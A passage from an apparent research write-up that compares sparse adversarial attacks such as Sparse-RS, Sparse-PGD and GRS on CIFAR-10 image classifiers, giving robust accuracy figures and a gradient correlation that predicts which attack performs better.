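| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| GRS | 3.1% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

Sparse-RS is the strongest member of the ensemble on the first network and the weakest on the other two. GRS leads on all three networks, but unprojected Sparse-PGD beat it on the L2-trained ResNet-18 discussed earlier.

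The choice of attack can change which network looks more robust. The XCiT looks slightly less robust than Wang and colleagues' L∞-trained network under PGD₀, equally robust under unprojected Sparse-PGD, and almost three times as robust under Sparse-RS.

The order of the two Sparse-PGD versions also changes. On the L2-trained WideResNet, the projected version was stronger on these 1,000 images, but on the full test set Zhong and Liu measured a robust accuracy of 13.5% under the projected version and 12.0% under the unprojected one. The smaller sample may explain part of the reversal, and the loss may explain the rest if Zhong and Liu used the cross-entropy they describe instead of the official script's adaptive loss.

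One gradient measurement in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects of removing a pixel, does indicate which kind of attack will work better. Across twelve CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was at least 0.36 on the five where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won. It was 0.07 on Wang and colleagues' L∞-trained network, 0.37 on the XCiT and 0.39 on the L2-trained network.
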